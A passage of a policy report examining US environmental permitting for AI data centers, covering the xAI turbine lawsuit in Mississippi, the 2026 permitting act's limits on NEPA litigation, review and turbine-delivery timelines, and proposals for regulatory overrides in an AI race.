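On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. Coleman (2026) explained in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* that this was unusual. The Clean Air Act blocks a citizen's lawsuit if the government is "diligently prosecuting" the same violation, but neither EPA nor Mississippi was prosecuting xAI. The department claimed a broader power to decide that nobody should enforce the law in a particular case. It called the lawsuit a threat to national security because the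 military used xAI's Grok model, including to select targets during the war in Iran.

The department compared the case with fraud lawsuits that private citizens bring in the government's name, which the Supreme Court has let the government dismiss. Coleman thought the comparison weak. Congress expressly allowed dismissal in the fraud statute but not in the Clean Air Act. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, a win for the department could have given the government a new way to control citizen suits under several statutes.

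Judge Debra Brown rejected the argument on October 19, 2026. She let the EPA administrator join the case but found that the statute gave the government no power to end it on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The government had already gone to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, but that court declined to pause the case.

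On October 30 Brown also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the lawsuit. She held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's federally approved air rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). That ruling weakens the state's reason for not requiring permits, but she has not yet ruled on whether xAI broke the law.

xAI may still come out ahead. Under the Clean Air Act, a court can impose a civil penalty of more than $120,000 a day for each violation. Over a year that comes to about $45 million, a small sum beside a data center that Daly and Condon (2026), in *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*, put at $20 billion. The total could be far higher if the court counted each turbine separately. An order to shut down would hurt the company more, but it had already run turbines in Southaven for more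 than a year by the time of Brown's rulings, and its permanent plant could be ready before the case ends. The limits on injunctions in the 2026 permitting act apply only to NEPA claims, so they do not protect xAI here.

Few companies could count on the same treatment. xAI had the support of Mississippi's governor, the state's environmental regulators and the Justice Department, but none of them has been able to stop a lawsuit against the company.

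### Exemptions and faster paperwork

Michael Gerrard, who founded Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law, told Harder that Trump was "attempting a wholesale bypass of environmental law". EPA describes the changes as streamlining that leaves protections in place. Gerrard's description fits what the administration has tried to do better than what it has achieved. The Justice Department tried to shield a power plant from citizen suits under the Clean Air Act, but lost. The measures finalized so far mostly save time or paperwork, and the rules on early construction and public comment are still proposals.

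The president's one real power of exemption under the Clean Air Act lets him excuse a plant from limits on hazardous air pollutants for two years at a time, if pollution controls are not available and national security requires it. Trump used this power in 2025 for dozens of coal plants. It does not cover the permits a company needs before building, which are in dispute in Southaven. The April 2026 DPA determinations, which waive no environmental law, do not cover them either.

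EPA could go further by regulating some temporary turbines as mobile equipment. John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told Harder that senior EPA officials had described a hurried proposal to do so. The agency prepared for this in its January 2026 turbine rule, which would exclude portable turbines from the standards for stationary ones if EPA later wrote separate standards for them. In the same rule, EPA acknowledged concern about how running many temporary turbines in one place would affect air quality.

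Such a rule would help data centers more than anything EPA has finished so far, because developers could start generating power without waiting for a stationary-source permit. It might not help xAI, since Brown based her ruling on Mississippi's air rules, which a new federal definition would not automatically change. Opponents would also challenge the rule in court, and they could cite EPA's concern about large groups of turbines.

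## The 2026 permitting act: general reform in place of exemptions

The presidential orders on data centers could not change what courts do about a NEPA violation, which only Congress can do. Congress did so in December 2026 for nearly every kind of project, from highways to wind farms. Under the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, agencies must still study a project's effects, but fewer people can sue over a bad study, and winning such a suit no longer stops construction. The act changes much less for violations of other environmental laws.

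### The 2024 bill and the SPEED Act

Senator Manchin, whose permitting bill had failed in 2022, tried again in July 2024 with John Barrasso, a Republican from Wyoming. Their Energy Permitting Reform Act would have given opponents of energy and mining projects 150 days to sue. It paired more oil and gas leasing with rules to help developers build long-distance power lines. The Senate energy committee approved the bill 15–4, but the full Senate never voted on it. House Republicans wanted bigger changes to NEPA and disliked the power line provisions, and Manchin gave up that December, weeks before leaving office.

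The House then wrote its own bill, the SPEED Act, sponsored by Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, and Jared Golden, a Maine Democrat. It would have narrowed the definition of a major federal action and set the same 150-day limit for NEPA claims, according to ENR's *Federal Permitting*. It also addressed effects that are speculative or separate from the project in time or place, according to the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)*. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court had already let agencies leave many of those effects out of their reviews.

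Golden and Westerman's original version would also have made it harder for an administration to reverse existing approvals. Democrats cared about this because the Trump administration had been stopping wind projects that already had permits. A late amendment excluded offshore wind, and several Democrats objected. The House passed the bill 221–196 on December 18, 2025. Four days later the Interior Department halted five offshore wind farms that were under construction, and the Senate's Democratic negotiators broke off talks.

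Members of the House also considered a law for AI alone. A March draft from the House Judiciary Committee (2026) would have barred courts from canceling a data center's permit, even if they found a legal violation in it. The draft covered violations of the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act as well as NEPA, so it would have protected data centers more fully than the general act does. But it offered nothing to senators who wanted power lines or wind farms, and ending debate on a bill in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Data centers had also become a liability in the midterm elections.

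### The September deal and the votes

The four leaders of the Senate's environment and energy committees released the general bill on September 30, 2026. They were Republicans Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee and Democrats Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse. Republicans obtained limits on NEPA lawsuits, while Democrats obtained easier approval of power lines between regions and "project certainty" rules to stop an administration from canceling permits for political reasons.

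The bill changed considerably before it passed, so many descriptions from October are out of date. Democrats on the energy (ENR) and environment (EPW) committees listed dozens of changes in their *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*. Some of the changes address critics' objections to the September draft.

The Senate inserted the new text into H.R. 2347, a tax bill that the House had passed by voice vote in April, according to the bill-tracking service LegiPlex. Because the House had already passed the bill, it could accept the Senate's version in a single vote without sending it to a committee. In a letter to House leaders, *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, the law professors Camacho, Glicksman, Andreen and colleagues (2026) objected that Congress had held no hearing and written no committee report, and that the public had roughly two days to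 read the 494-page substitute before the first Senate vote on November 9.

The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on November 19, and the House agreed 249–176 on December 1. President Trump signed it two days later at the Interior Department, promising the "largest investment boom in U.S. infrastructure" since the interstate highways (Portuondo, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*, Politico, 2026). The administration put the new energy investment at $1.5 trillion. A coalition of nearly 1,000 business organizations supported the act, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Celebrates President Trump’s Signing of Permitting Reform into Law* (2026).

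### Which projects still need a review

The act adds to the list of actions that do not count as major federal actions and so need no NEPA review. One addition covers federally funded broadband along a route that an agency has already studied. Another covers projects with Department of Transportation funding if the federal share is less than $10 million. Camacho and colleagues say the act also exempts expansions of gas pipelines.

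Agencies also get more ways to avoid a full study. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026), which covers the bill as introduced, describes several:

- An agency can combine two or more categorical exclusions to cover one project.
- It can rely on a state, tribal or other federal review that does the same job as a NEPA review.
- Once the lead agency has chosen the level of review, other agencies have to accept its choice.

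The November substitute added a provision that lets an agency reuse analysis from a different but similar project. This might have helped the Nevada data center that Interior officials approved using a solar plant's review. Its developer would still have to argue that a data center is similar to a solar plant, which is doubtful because the two differ in water and power use, noise and emissions.

Deadlines are stricter too, and a project's sponsor can enforce them in court. Under the September draft, if an agency missed a deadline, its senior career staff had to spend at least half their working week on the overdue review, and its head could not travel more than 25 miles from the office on official business until the agency finished. The substitute kept the travel ban and clarified that it could apply to the head of the Army Corps of Engineers.

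### Who can sue, where and for what

Opponents of a federal approval now have 150 days to challenge it under NEPA, down from as many as six years. In *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo attacking the September draft, the environmental lawyer David Bookbinder (2026) said the shorter deadline was less harmful than it looked, because plaintiffs usually sue quickly anyway and the draft let them start with a one-page petition.

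Bookbinder was more worried about the rule that only people who commented during the review can sue. Courts used to let a plaintiff raise any issue that anyone had put to the agency, because the agency had already had a chance to respond. The September draft limited plaintiffs to issues they had raised themselves. If one group warned about groundwater and another about noise, the second could not take up the groundwater claim when the first ran out of money. The comment rule does not apply to projects whose comment periods came before the act.

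NEPA cases now begin in a federal appeals court, which removes one round of litigation. Most go to the court for the region where the project is. Cases about projects under the Federal Power Act or the Natural Gas Act, including gas pipelines, go to the D.C. Circuit. Lawyers cautioned in Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* that skipping the trial court would not necessarily be faster.

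The change in remedies matters more than any of this. A court that finds a study flawed can now only send it back to the agency, and the project's approval remains in effect while the agency corrects the study. A court can still issue a preliminary injunction for a violation of another statute, but the September draft required plaintiffs to show a "substantial likelihood" of winning, a higher standard than usual.

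### Whether NEPA still has any force

Bookbinder argued that agencies will now put as little effort as possible into NEPA studies, because a bad study doesn't put the project at risk. The act's text supports this argument. A company has little reason to pay for a careful study if a careless one protects its permit equally well. A corrected study may also arrive after the company has finished building.

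Bookbinder also conceded in a footnote that the new remedy changes existing practice less than people might think. Judges had already become reluctant to cancel permits over NEPA violations because the agency usually reaches the same decision again, and *Seven County* had made them more reluctant. The act therefore removes a risk that was already shrinking but still mattered to lenders, who could not know in advance which judge would hear a case.

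The act's effect on public participation is mixed. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), an explainer from a think tank that favored the bill, points out that the act writes public comment into NEPA. This is a gain because the White House withdrew the government-wide NEPA rules in 2025 and left comment periods largely to each agency. But faster reviews give neighbors less time to learn about a project and organize, and those who miss the comment period lose the right to sue.

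Camacho and colleagues also warned that this or any later president could use the limits on remedies as a model for shielding unilateral actions on immigration, public health or voting. Congress would still have to pass similar limits for those subjects, because the act's limits do not cover them.

### Protection for permits already issued

Project opponents file most NEPA lawsuits, but a developer can also lose a permit because a new administration dislikes wind turbines or pipelines. An agency normally has to give a court a reasonable explanation for revoking a permit, but the developer may run out of money while the case continues. Section 1401 of the act lets agencies revoke, reopen or suspend a covered project's permits only in listed circumstances. *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026), a summary by the conservative clean-energy group ClearPath Action, calls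 this a guarantee that a permit holds once an agency grants it.

If an agency breaks the rule, the developer can sue but must prove bad faith to win additional damages. A judge must approve any settlement, and the money has to go toward building the project.

Section 1402 lets a developer seek compensation if an agency denied its permit application in bad faith. The developer can use a pattern of denials for the same type of project as evidence. Camacho and colleagues objected that developers could collect 50% to 100% of their construction costs from taxpayers by showing a substantial rise in denials. Their objection does not mention that the November substitute lets the government rebut this evidence with a lawful reason for the pattern.

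Critics called the protected permits "forever permits". In October Bookbinder wrote that no agency could make one stricter, whatever happened later. The substitute weakened that objection by adding two reasons for acting against a permit, harm to human health and harm to the environment. It also dropped a requirement for "clear and convincing evidence" and stated that section 1401 does not limit any authority under any applicable law.

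An agency might argue that that last clause preserves all its existing powers to change permits, which would leave developers with little certainty. A developer would reply that Congress cannot have meant to cancel the section's main purpose in its final lines. Courts will have to decide how much protection developers still have.

### Whether every energy source benefits

Supporters presented project certainty as protection for all kinds of energy, and it does help some wind farms. Under a special rule, if a court has already blocked an agency's action against a project, the agency needs a court order to take further action against it. The rule applies to the offshore wind farms that the Interior Department halted in December 2025, since judges soon let construction resume. The SPEED Act's amendment would have left such projects unprotected.

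The protection is weaker for projects that are still seeking approval. The substitute requires a covered project to have every federal permit it needs for construction or operation before it can use section 1401. The section will protect a gas pipeline approved in 2026 from a president who takes office in 2029, but it won't protect a solar farm still waiting for its last permit from the current president. The solar farm's developer would have to rely on the act's deadlines or prove bad faith under section 1402. Although the act is written neutrally, its first beneficiaries will mostly be projects that the Trump administration chooses to approve.

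Whitehouse, one of the Democratic negotiators, wanted the act to produce more renewable energy, according to Portuondo. In its letter *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (S. 5653)* (2026), the clean-energy advocacy group C2ES Action cites modeling it helped commission, which found lower electricity prices and lower carbon dioxide emissions from power plants. The group hired the law firm Arnold & Porter to analyze legal objections that seventeen state attorneys general had raised on November 9. It acknowledged that reasonable states might weigh the questions differently.

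Camacho and colleagues had pointed out in their letter four days earlier that the most-cited modeling projected household savings of only $50 to $78 a year, and not until 2040. They also noted that even the most favorable modeling included a scenario in which emissions stayed near current levels. The new power lines could take a decade or more to build, so neither side's forecast can be properly tested soon.

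### Data centers and the cost of the grid

A large data center may need new power lines and substations, and a utility can spread the cost over all its customers. The act includes a section on "ratepayer protection", which the Institute for Progress says aims to "make data centers pay for every cost they create". As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) also has a section on collecting data about "computational load entities", which include data centers.

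Congress can affect only part of a household's electricity bill this way. Federal regulators oversee interstate transmission charges, but states set most retail rates, and a state commission can still decide how much of a utility's local spending households pay. The rule also matters little for a data center that generates all its own power, because it adds few costs to the grid. If anything, making developers pay for their grid connections gives them another reason to install gas turbines.

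Supporters and opponents both made exaggerated claims about the act's effect on data centers, according to Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). Some supporters said the act would not help data centers at all. Within hours of the bill's release, opponents were planning to link it to data centers in their messages.

Camacho and colleagues call the act a fast lane for gas-powered data centers. They estimate that nine of the country's ten largest power plants will serve data centers if developers build the largest gas plants now proposed for them. The act helps such plants get fuel by exempting pipeline expansions and protecting new pipelines from NEPA suits. It also makes data centers on federal land easier to defend in court. Joule Post reports that nationwide wetland permits, one of which now lists data centers, will last ten years instead of five.

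But the September text has no title on the Clean Air Act or local zoning. The state air permit and the county's rezoning vote therefore remain the main obstacles for the data center on private farmland.

The September text also has no section on emergencies or national security. The closest thing to a defense exception that Bookbinder found was a trivial provision that would exempt the defense secretary from the travel ban for missed deadlines. A president who wanted to waive environmental law for an AI project in the name of national security would have to rely on older statutes, such as the defense clause of the Endangered Species Act. Agencies have until June 1, 2027, to rewrite their NEPA procedures, and the Interior Department will have to decide then what to do with its 14-day emergency reviews.

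### A pipeline lawsuit under the new rules

Suppose federal regulators approve a 300-mile gas pipeline through a national forest in 2028. A landowners' group believes the project's environmental study greatly underestimated how much soil would wash into streams, which was also an issue in the Mountain Valley litigation.

The group must have commented during the review, and to be safe it should have raised erosion in its own comments. It has 150 days to file. Because the pipeline falls under the Natural Gas Act, the NEPA case goes to the D.C. Circuit instead of the regional court that repeatedly ruled against Mountain Valley. Manchin sought that transfer for one pipeline in 2022, and it now applies to NEPA claims over every interstate gas pipeline.

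If the group wins, the court sends the study back and the Forest Service starts a new one. The agency's approval remains valid in the meantime, so crews can keep digging through the forest. If the new study confirms that the streams will fill with mud, the agency could try to change the permit, but it would first have to show that section 1401 allows it to, and the pipeline may already be in the ground by then.

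The result could be different if the group also shows that the pipeline would jeopardize an endangered fish. The remand rule applies only to NEPA claims, so a court could still stop construction under the Endangered Species Act. If the government wrote its opinion on the fish as part of the NEPA review, the endangered-species claim also goes to the D.C. Circuit. The pipeline still needs a water-quality certificate from each state it crosses. The substitute lets each state decide which conditions are necessary to protect its water, and a state can still refuse the certificate.

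Mountain Valley would therefore have kept only some of its approvals under these rules. Two of the last obstacles before Congress intervened, the 2022 ruling about endangered fish and the 2023 ruling against West Virginia's water certificate, did not depend on NEPA.

### Whether Congress still needs single-project laws

| Obstacle | Under the 2026 act | Under a law like section 324 |
|---|---|---|
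| A flawed NEPA study | The approval stands while the agency corrects the study | Congress ratifies the approval and ends the lawsuit |
| A violation of the Endangered Species Act | A court can still stop the project | Congress ratifies the approval and ends the lawsuit |
| A federal permit not yet issued | The agency faces deadlines but can refuse | The agency must issue the permit by a set date |
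| A missing state water certificate | The state can refuse | The federal permit can go ahead without it |
| A later administration that opposes the project | It can revoke permits only for listed reasons | It must keep the permits in force |
| A state air permit or county zoning | No direct change | No change unless Congress names them |

A developer whose only problem is a NEPA suit now has little reason to ask Congress for a special law. Such laws could therefore become rarer, since a NEPA suit was the main obstacle to the Alaska pipeline's permits once Congress had widened the right-of-way. The government also has less need to declare an old study sufficient, because a weak study no longer puts the permit at risk.

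Special laws remain more powerful against everything else in the table. They are also faster for a project that has not finished its review, because Congress can order an agency to issue a permit before the study exists. The general act may also leave Congress with the hardest cases. Once NEPA suits stop blocking projects, the developers who still ask for help will tend to be those who have trouble with the pollution and wildlife laws. To help them, members would have to vote openly to excuse a named project from limits on actual harm, which is harder to defend than ending a dispute over paperwork.

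## How much time review takes and what an override could save

The time a special law or other override could save depends on what else a project is waiting for. A full federal environmental review typically takes two to three years, but gas turbines and grid connections can take longer. An override can save years for a company that has its equipment and needs only permission, but it may save nothing for one that has yet to order turbines. Most data centers probably never face a full federal review.

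### How long impact statements take

The most complete federal figures are in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). The council, a White House office that oversees NEPA, measured the time from the agency's first public notice to the final document for 1,903 impact statements. The median fell from 3.6 years for statements finished in 2019 to 2.2 years for those finished in 2024. Agencies usually took almost three more months to issue a decision.

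The length of individual reviews varies widely. Agencies finished 542 of the statements, or 28%, within two years, but 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The council did not try to explain the slowest reviews. It counted every month between the two dates, even if work had stopped because the developer changed its plans. It also left out the time developers spend on an application before the first notice. The figures show how long companies wait, but not how much of the wait an override would remove.

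Agencies can also speed up reviews without an override. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished the impact statement for TerraPower's planned reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in 17 months instead of the scheduled 24. Since July 2025, developers have been able to pay 125% of a study's cost for a one-year deadline, according to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard*, an online tracker. Federal regulators have also shortened the wait between finishing a gas pipeline's study and approving the pipeline, from 178 days under President Biden to 102 in the first 11 months of President Trump's second term, according to E&E News' *Mixed results for Trump’s fossil energy permitting sprint*.

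Most energy projects need a much less extensive review than an impact statement. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026), a report for the environmental group Clean Air Task Force, found that 91% of about 32,000 federal energy reviews were categorical exclusions, which take days or weeks. But agencies tended to study larger solar projects more closely than smaller ones, so a huge data center campus that needs federal approval is more likely than the average project to need a full statement.

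### How often opponents sue, and how long the cases last

Estimates of how often opponents sue range from almost never to more than half the time, depending on which projects researchers count. In *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, Ruple and Race studied 1,499 federal court opinions from 2001 to 2013 and concluded that opponents challenged only one NEPA decision in 450. But most of those decisions concerned minor actions that nobody had much reason to contest. Bennon and Wilson, in a passage reproduced by The Smokey Wire (2023), called such calculations "underwhelming" as a guide to infrastructure. They looked only at energy and transportation projects with full impact statements and found lawsuits over 64% of the solar projects and 38% of the wind projects.

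The best-known estimate of delay comes from *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that wants faster permitting. It analyzed 387 NEPA cases in federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022, of which agencies won about 80%. On average, 4.2 years passed between publication of an environmental review and the end of the appeal. For energy projects, the institute put the delay at 3.9 years, although agencies won 71% of those cases.

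The institute's 4.2-year average counts from when an agency published its review, before anyone had sued, and covers shorter environmental assessments as well as impact statements. MacGregor, King and Kuehl (2024) misread it in *Legislative hearing on H.R. 6129, H.J. Res. 168, and a Discussion Draft*, which told House Republicans that lawsuits over impact statements take 4.2 years on average to resolve. The figure also does not measure lost construction time, since a company can often build while a case continues.

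The Breakthrough Institute later added trial courts and expanded its sample to more than 1,400 cases. In *The Procedural Hangover*, the median project spent 19 months in court, and 7% spent more than six years. For energy projects, the median time from final approval to the last ruling was three years. Only 26% of rulings identified a flaw and ordered the agency to fix it.

Agencies have continued to win most appeals. The National Association of Environmental Professionals counted 32 appeals court decisions on NEPA in 2025. Agencies won 22 outright and lost three outright, and most of the others were mixed.

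### Projects with and without lawsuits

To measure how much time a lawsuit adds, researchers have to compare projects that opponents challenged in court with those they did not. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* makes that comparison for wind, solar and geothermal projects larger than 20 megawatts that completed a NEPA review between 2009 and 2023. Opponents sued over 12 of the 32 solar projects and eight of the 16 wind projects that had full impact statements.

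Wind and solar projects that faced a lawsuit took an average of 41.2 months to go from federal approval to operation, compared with 40.9 months for those that did not.

The near tie comes from opposite results for wind and solar projects, so it does not prove that lawsuits are harmless. Challenged wind projects took about 16 months longer than unchallenged ones, while challenged solar projects took about 15 months less. Many of the challenged solar projects were on a federal fast track, and their developers had to start construction by September 30, 2011, to qualify for loan guarantees. That deadline may explain why those projects finished sooner.

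The averages also leave out projects that never opened. Lawsuits caused or contributed to the cancellation of three projects and seriously delayed six others. Four solar projects were running before the appeals courts ruled. The sample was too small for Resources for the Future to test statistically whether lawsuits caused delay.

Hurrying a review may also provoke lawsuits. Opponents sued over ten solar and three wind projects on the fast track, arguing that the government had rushed its studies and its talks with tribes. Resources for the Future found no new lawsuits against the Bureau of Land Management's renewable energy reviews after early 2014. Opponents had lost most of the earlier cases, and the bureau and developers may have learned to choose less sensitive sites and negotiate sooner.

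### Why the averages can mislead

Opponents are more likely to sue over large projects in sensitive places, which would probably have taken longer anyway. *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, criticizes Breakthrough's larger study for covering only projects that went to court. An earlier Legal Planet post, *Collecting useful data on NEPA*, objects that appeals are a poor sample of all lawsuits. Cases that reach an appeals court have generally lasted longer than those that end in a settlement or at trial, so the 4.2-year average is probably too high for a typical lawsuit.

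These studies omit other effects of litigation. Some developers shrink a project, drop it or never propose it because they fear a lawsuit. The company behind the Panoche Valley solar farm in California agreed to shrink it while environmental groups could still appeal. After a tribe won a court order halting the Imperial Valley solar project, a new owner moved it to nearby farmland.

A company can arrange loans, sign up customers and wait for equipment while its project is under review, so that time is not always lost. Even the unchallenged wind and solar projects took almost three and a half years to start operating after federal approval, so the review was far from their only source of delay.

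A longer study may also prevent a lawsuit. Ruple and Race found that opponents were less likely to sue over impact statements that had taken longer to prepare. The 2026 permitting act has weakened this reason for taking more time.

### How many data centers face federal review

Many data centers avoid a federal study. In *The 'time-consuming' permits dozens of data centers are skipping*, Willson (2026) reported on an analysis of 95 Army Corps documents and permit records from January 2024 to June 2026. At least 26 data centers under construction in wetlands or streams had streamlined permits, which the Corps can issue without asking for public comment on the site. Dozens more, in states such as Texas, Utah and West Virginia, had no federal wetlands permit.

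A 2023 Supreme Court ruling made this easier by reducing the number of wetlands and streams that the Clean Water Act protects. In 2025 EPA told regulators to apply the ruling even more strictly. The developers of a site in Milam County, Texas, then withdrew their permit request. The site covers more than 600 acres and belongs to Stargate, the data center venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

These records point to at least 50 data centers that avoided an individual wetlands permit, but they do not show what share of all data centers that is. In dry states, some developers may never contact the Corps, so their projects would not appear in its records. Solar farms offer a rough comparison because they also need large, flat sites. About 95% of installed solar capacity is on private land, according to Zapatka and Landau, and most of those projects need no NEPA decision.

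If data centers are similar, perhaps 5% to 10% of large ones need an environmental assessment or impact statement for the campus itself, though this is a guess. The share would be higher if it included campuses whose power lines or gas pipelines need federal review.

### Waiting for power

A data center takes one to three years to build, but the grid infrastructure to power it can take five to 15, according to Mercer's *Why some data centers wait years for electricity* (2026). Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled* describes queues for large grid connections as the main reason otherwise viable AI campuses miss their planned opening dates.

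Power plants also face long queues to connect to the grid. Those that started operating in 2025 did so a median of five years after requesting a connection, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported an average of more than eight years in PJM, the grid that serves 13 states and Washington, D.C.

Data centers wait in a different queue from power plants because they draw power instead of supplying it, but a shortage of new plants can still delay them. Electrical Contractor reports an average wait of seven years for a 100-megawatt connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market. A one-gigawatt campus would need ten times as much power.

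A company that generates its own electricity can avoid the grid queue but has to wait for turbines. GE Vernova (2026), a major manufacturer, said its turbine orders and reservations had grown from 100 to 116 gigawatts in one quarter. In July 2026 it was taking reservations for delivery in 2031, according to *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026). In August, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* (Penrod, 2026) reported that Siemens Energy had nearly 70 gigawatts on order and waits of three years or more.

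Manufacturers are adding capacity. Mitsubishi has a backlog of 35 gigawatts for its largest turbines and plans to double its output (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). But the queue may not shorten soon. Siemens Energy executives said in November that demand could stay high through 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*).

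Large transformers, which a campus needs whether it uses the grid or its own power plant, take two to four years to get from most manufacturers. *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) reports that skilled workers are also scarce. An exemption from environmental law would not increase the supply of transformers, turbines or electricians.

### A one-gigawatt campus

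Suppose a company plans a one-gigawatt data center campus, which would use about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Unlike most data centers, it needs a federal permit and a full impact statement. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The federal review and decision take 30 months, close to the recent median.
- The state air permit and county rezoning take 12 months, at the same time as the federal review.
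- Construction takes 24 months and starts once the company has every approval.
- The company orders its equipment or grid connection on the first day.
- Crews need six months to install and test turbines after delivery, and can do this while they finish the buildings.
- Transformers arrive before the company needs them, and no lawsuit stops the work.

The campus can open only when both the buildings and the power supply are ready. With a full review, the buildings are ready in month 54. An override that removes only the federal review leaves 12 months of state and local approvals, so the buildings are ready in month 36.

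| Power supply | Power ready | Opens with full review | Opens with override | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved turbines that arrive in month 18 | Month 24 | Month 54 | Month 36 | 18 months |
| New turbines with a three-year wait | Month 42 | Month 54 | Month 42 | 12 months |
| New turbines with a five-year wait | Month 66 | Month 66 | Month 66 | None |
| Grid connection with a seven-year wait | Month 84 | Month 84 | Month 84 | None |

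The override helps most when the company has already reserved its turbines. Similarly, the developers of the Alaska oil pipeline and the Mountain Valley Pipeline had most of the materials they needed when Congress acted. If the company instead faced a five-year wait for turbines, it could go through the whole federal review and still finish the buildings a year before it had power.

The time an override saves also depends on how long the review would take. If the company paid for a one-year impact statement and the agency needed three more months to decide, the buildings would be ready in month 39. An override would save only three months, even if the company had reserved turbines. If the review took six years, as a minority of reviews do, the same override would save five years.

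Before the 2026 permitting act, an override could have saved more time if the project faced a lawsuit. If lenders had refused to fund construction during a 19-month case, the campus with reserved turbines would have opened in month 73. An override that also barred the lawsuit would have saved just over three years.

A campus that needs no federal approval, like the one on private farmland described earlier, has its buildings ready in month 36 with or without a NEPA exemption. A waiver as broad as the one for border barriers could let the campus open in month 24, but only if the turbines were ready by then.

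### Speeding up the power supply

When turbine delivery is the slowest step, a government can save more time by changing who gets turbines first than by overriding review. If it used the Defense Production Act to deliver turbines in month 18 to the company that faced a five-year wait, the campus would open in month 54 instead of month 66, even with a full review. Overriding the review as well would move the opening to month 36, saving another 18 months, although the override would save nothing on its own.

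An override can shorten the wait for a grid connection if federal review is part of that wait. Suppose the seven-year connection depends on a new power line through a national forest, and the line's own review accounts for 30 months of the delay. Exempting the line would make power available in month 54, when the buildings would be ready even after a full review of the campus, so the project would finish two and a half years sooner. Exempting only the campus would save no time because the buildings would still have to wait for power.

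Companies can also avoid the wait for large turbines by bringing in smaller ones on trailers, as xAI did. If a company can get those within a few months, getting permission becomes the slowest step again.

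## Would governments grant overrides in an AI race? Arguments, forecasts and public opposition

An override can save years for a company that has its power equipment but lacks permission to build. Forecasters and advocates disagree about whether governments would grant one for AI. Some expect leaders to set environmental law aside quickly once they treat AI as a security contest. Others expect voters and local governments to block this, since most Americans now oppose having a data center near their home. Another argument is that overrides would matter little, because turbines and grid connections take longer to get than permits.

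### Scenarios and proposals for fast overrides

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the security argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, which combines predictions with policy advice. He expected the US government to take charge of advanced AI development by about 2027 or 2028, and wanted the largest computing clusters built in the United States rather than in Middle Eastern dictatorships. He blamed NEPA, utility regulation and slow permitting for turning projects of a few years into decade-long ones, and called for broad deregulation.

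In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, the United States and China set up special economic zones in mid-2028 where "red tape is waived" for new factories and laboratories. By then, AI systems far more capable than any human are advising politicians and have persuaded each government that the other is building terrifying weapons. AI 2027 does not explain which laws the governments waive or how Congress comes to agree. It therefore gives little guidance on what a government would do in calmer conditions.

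Earlier in the same story, the White House considers using the Defense Production Act to take data centers from trailing companies and give them to the leading one. This would raise the leader's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%. The act no longer includes a requisition power, so the president would probably need a new law to seize the buildings, though Title I might let him allocate their services. Either way, a government could reassign existing computers much faster than it could build new ones, and it would not need an environmental permit.

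The most detailed American proposal comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that favored the 2026 permitting act. In early 2025 it called for "special compute zones", each with data centers drawing at least 5 gigawatts. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants, and companies would have to protect their AI models from theft by foreign states. IFP suggested federal land, existing nuclear sites and retiring coal plants as locations.

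The administration has since used several of the legal tools that IFP listed. In July 2025, President Trump told agencies to write categorical exclusions for data centers, and in April 2026 he made DPA money available for energy projects. Defense Secretary Hegseth invoked the national security clause of the Endangered Species Act, though for Gulf drilling.

IFP's boldest idea was that the DPA phrase "without regard to the limitations of existing law" might let agencies waive NEPA and displace state environmental rules and local zoning. Officials have not tried this, and IFP conceded that it would break with current practice, under which DPA projects have gone through NEPA review. As discussed earlier, the phrase more naturally refers to procurement law.

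IFP also suggested classifying some environmental reviews, which would make it harder for opponents to sue. It cited *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), in which the Supreme Court held that the Navy did not have to release a study of possible nuclear weapons storage. The case for secrecy is weaker for a commercial data center, because its turbines are in public view.

Anthropic, the AI company, proposed in 2025 that the Defense and Energy departments lease land for data centers, "avoiding the need for state and local zoning". Anthropic would benefit from the proposal, since it needs large data centers to train its models. It pointed out that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of power in a year, compared with several dozen in the United States. An article in C3 News Mag went further, proposing that the Energy Department be able to override local decisions inside special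 compute zones.

A White House spokesperson told Harder that Trump's data center policies were cementing American dominance over China in AI, and the Justice Department cited national security when it tried to end the lawsuit over xAI's turbines. Yet neither Congress nor the president has exempted a private data center from environmental law, which suggests that talk of a security contest is not enough to produce an override. People who expect fast overrides can reply that the AI race has not yet produced a shock like Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

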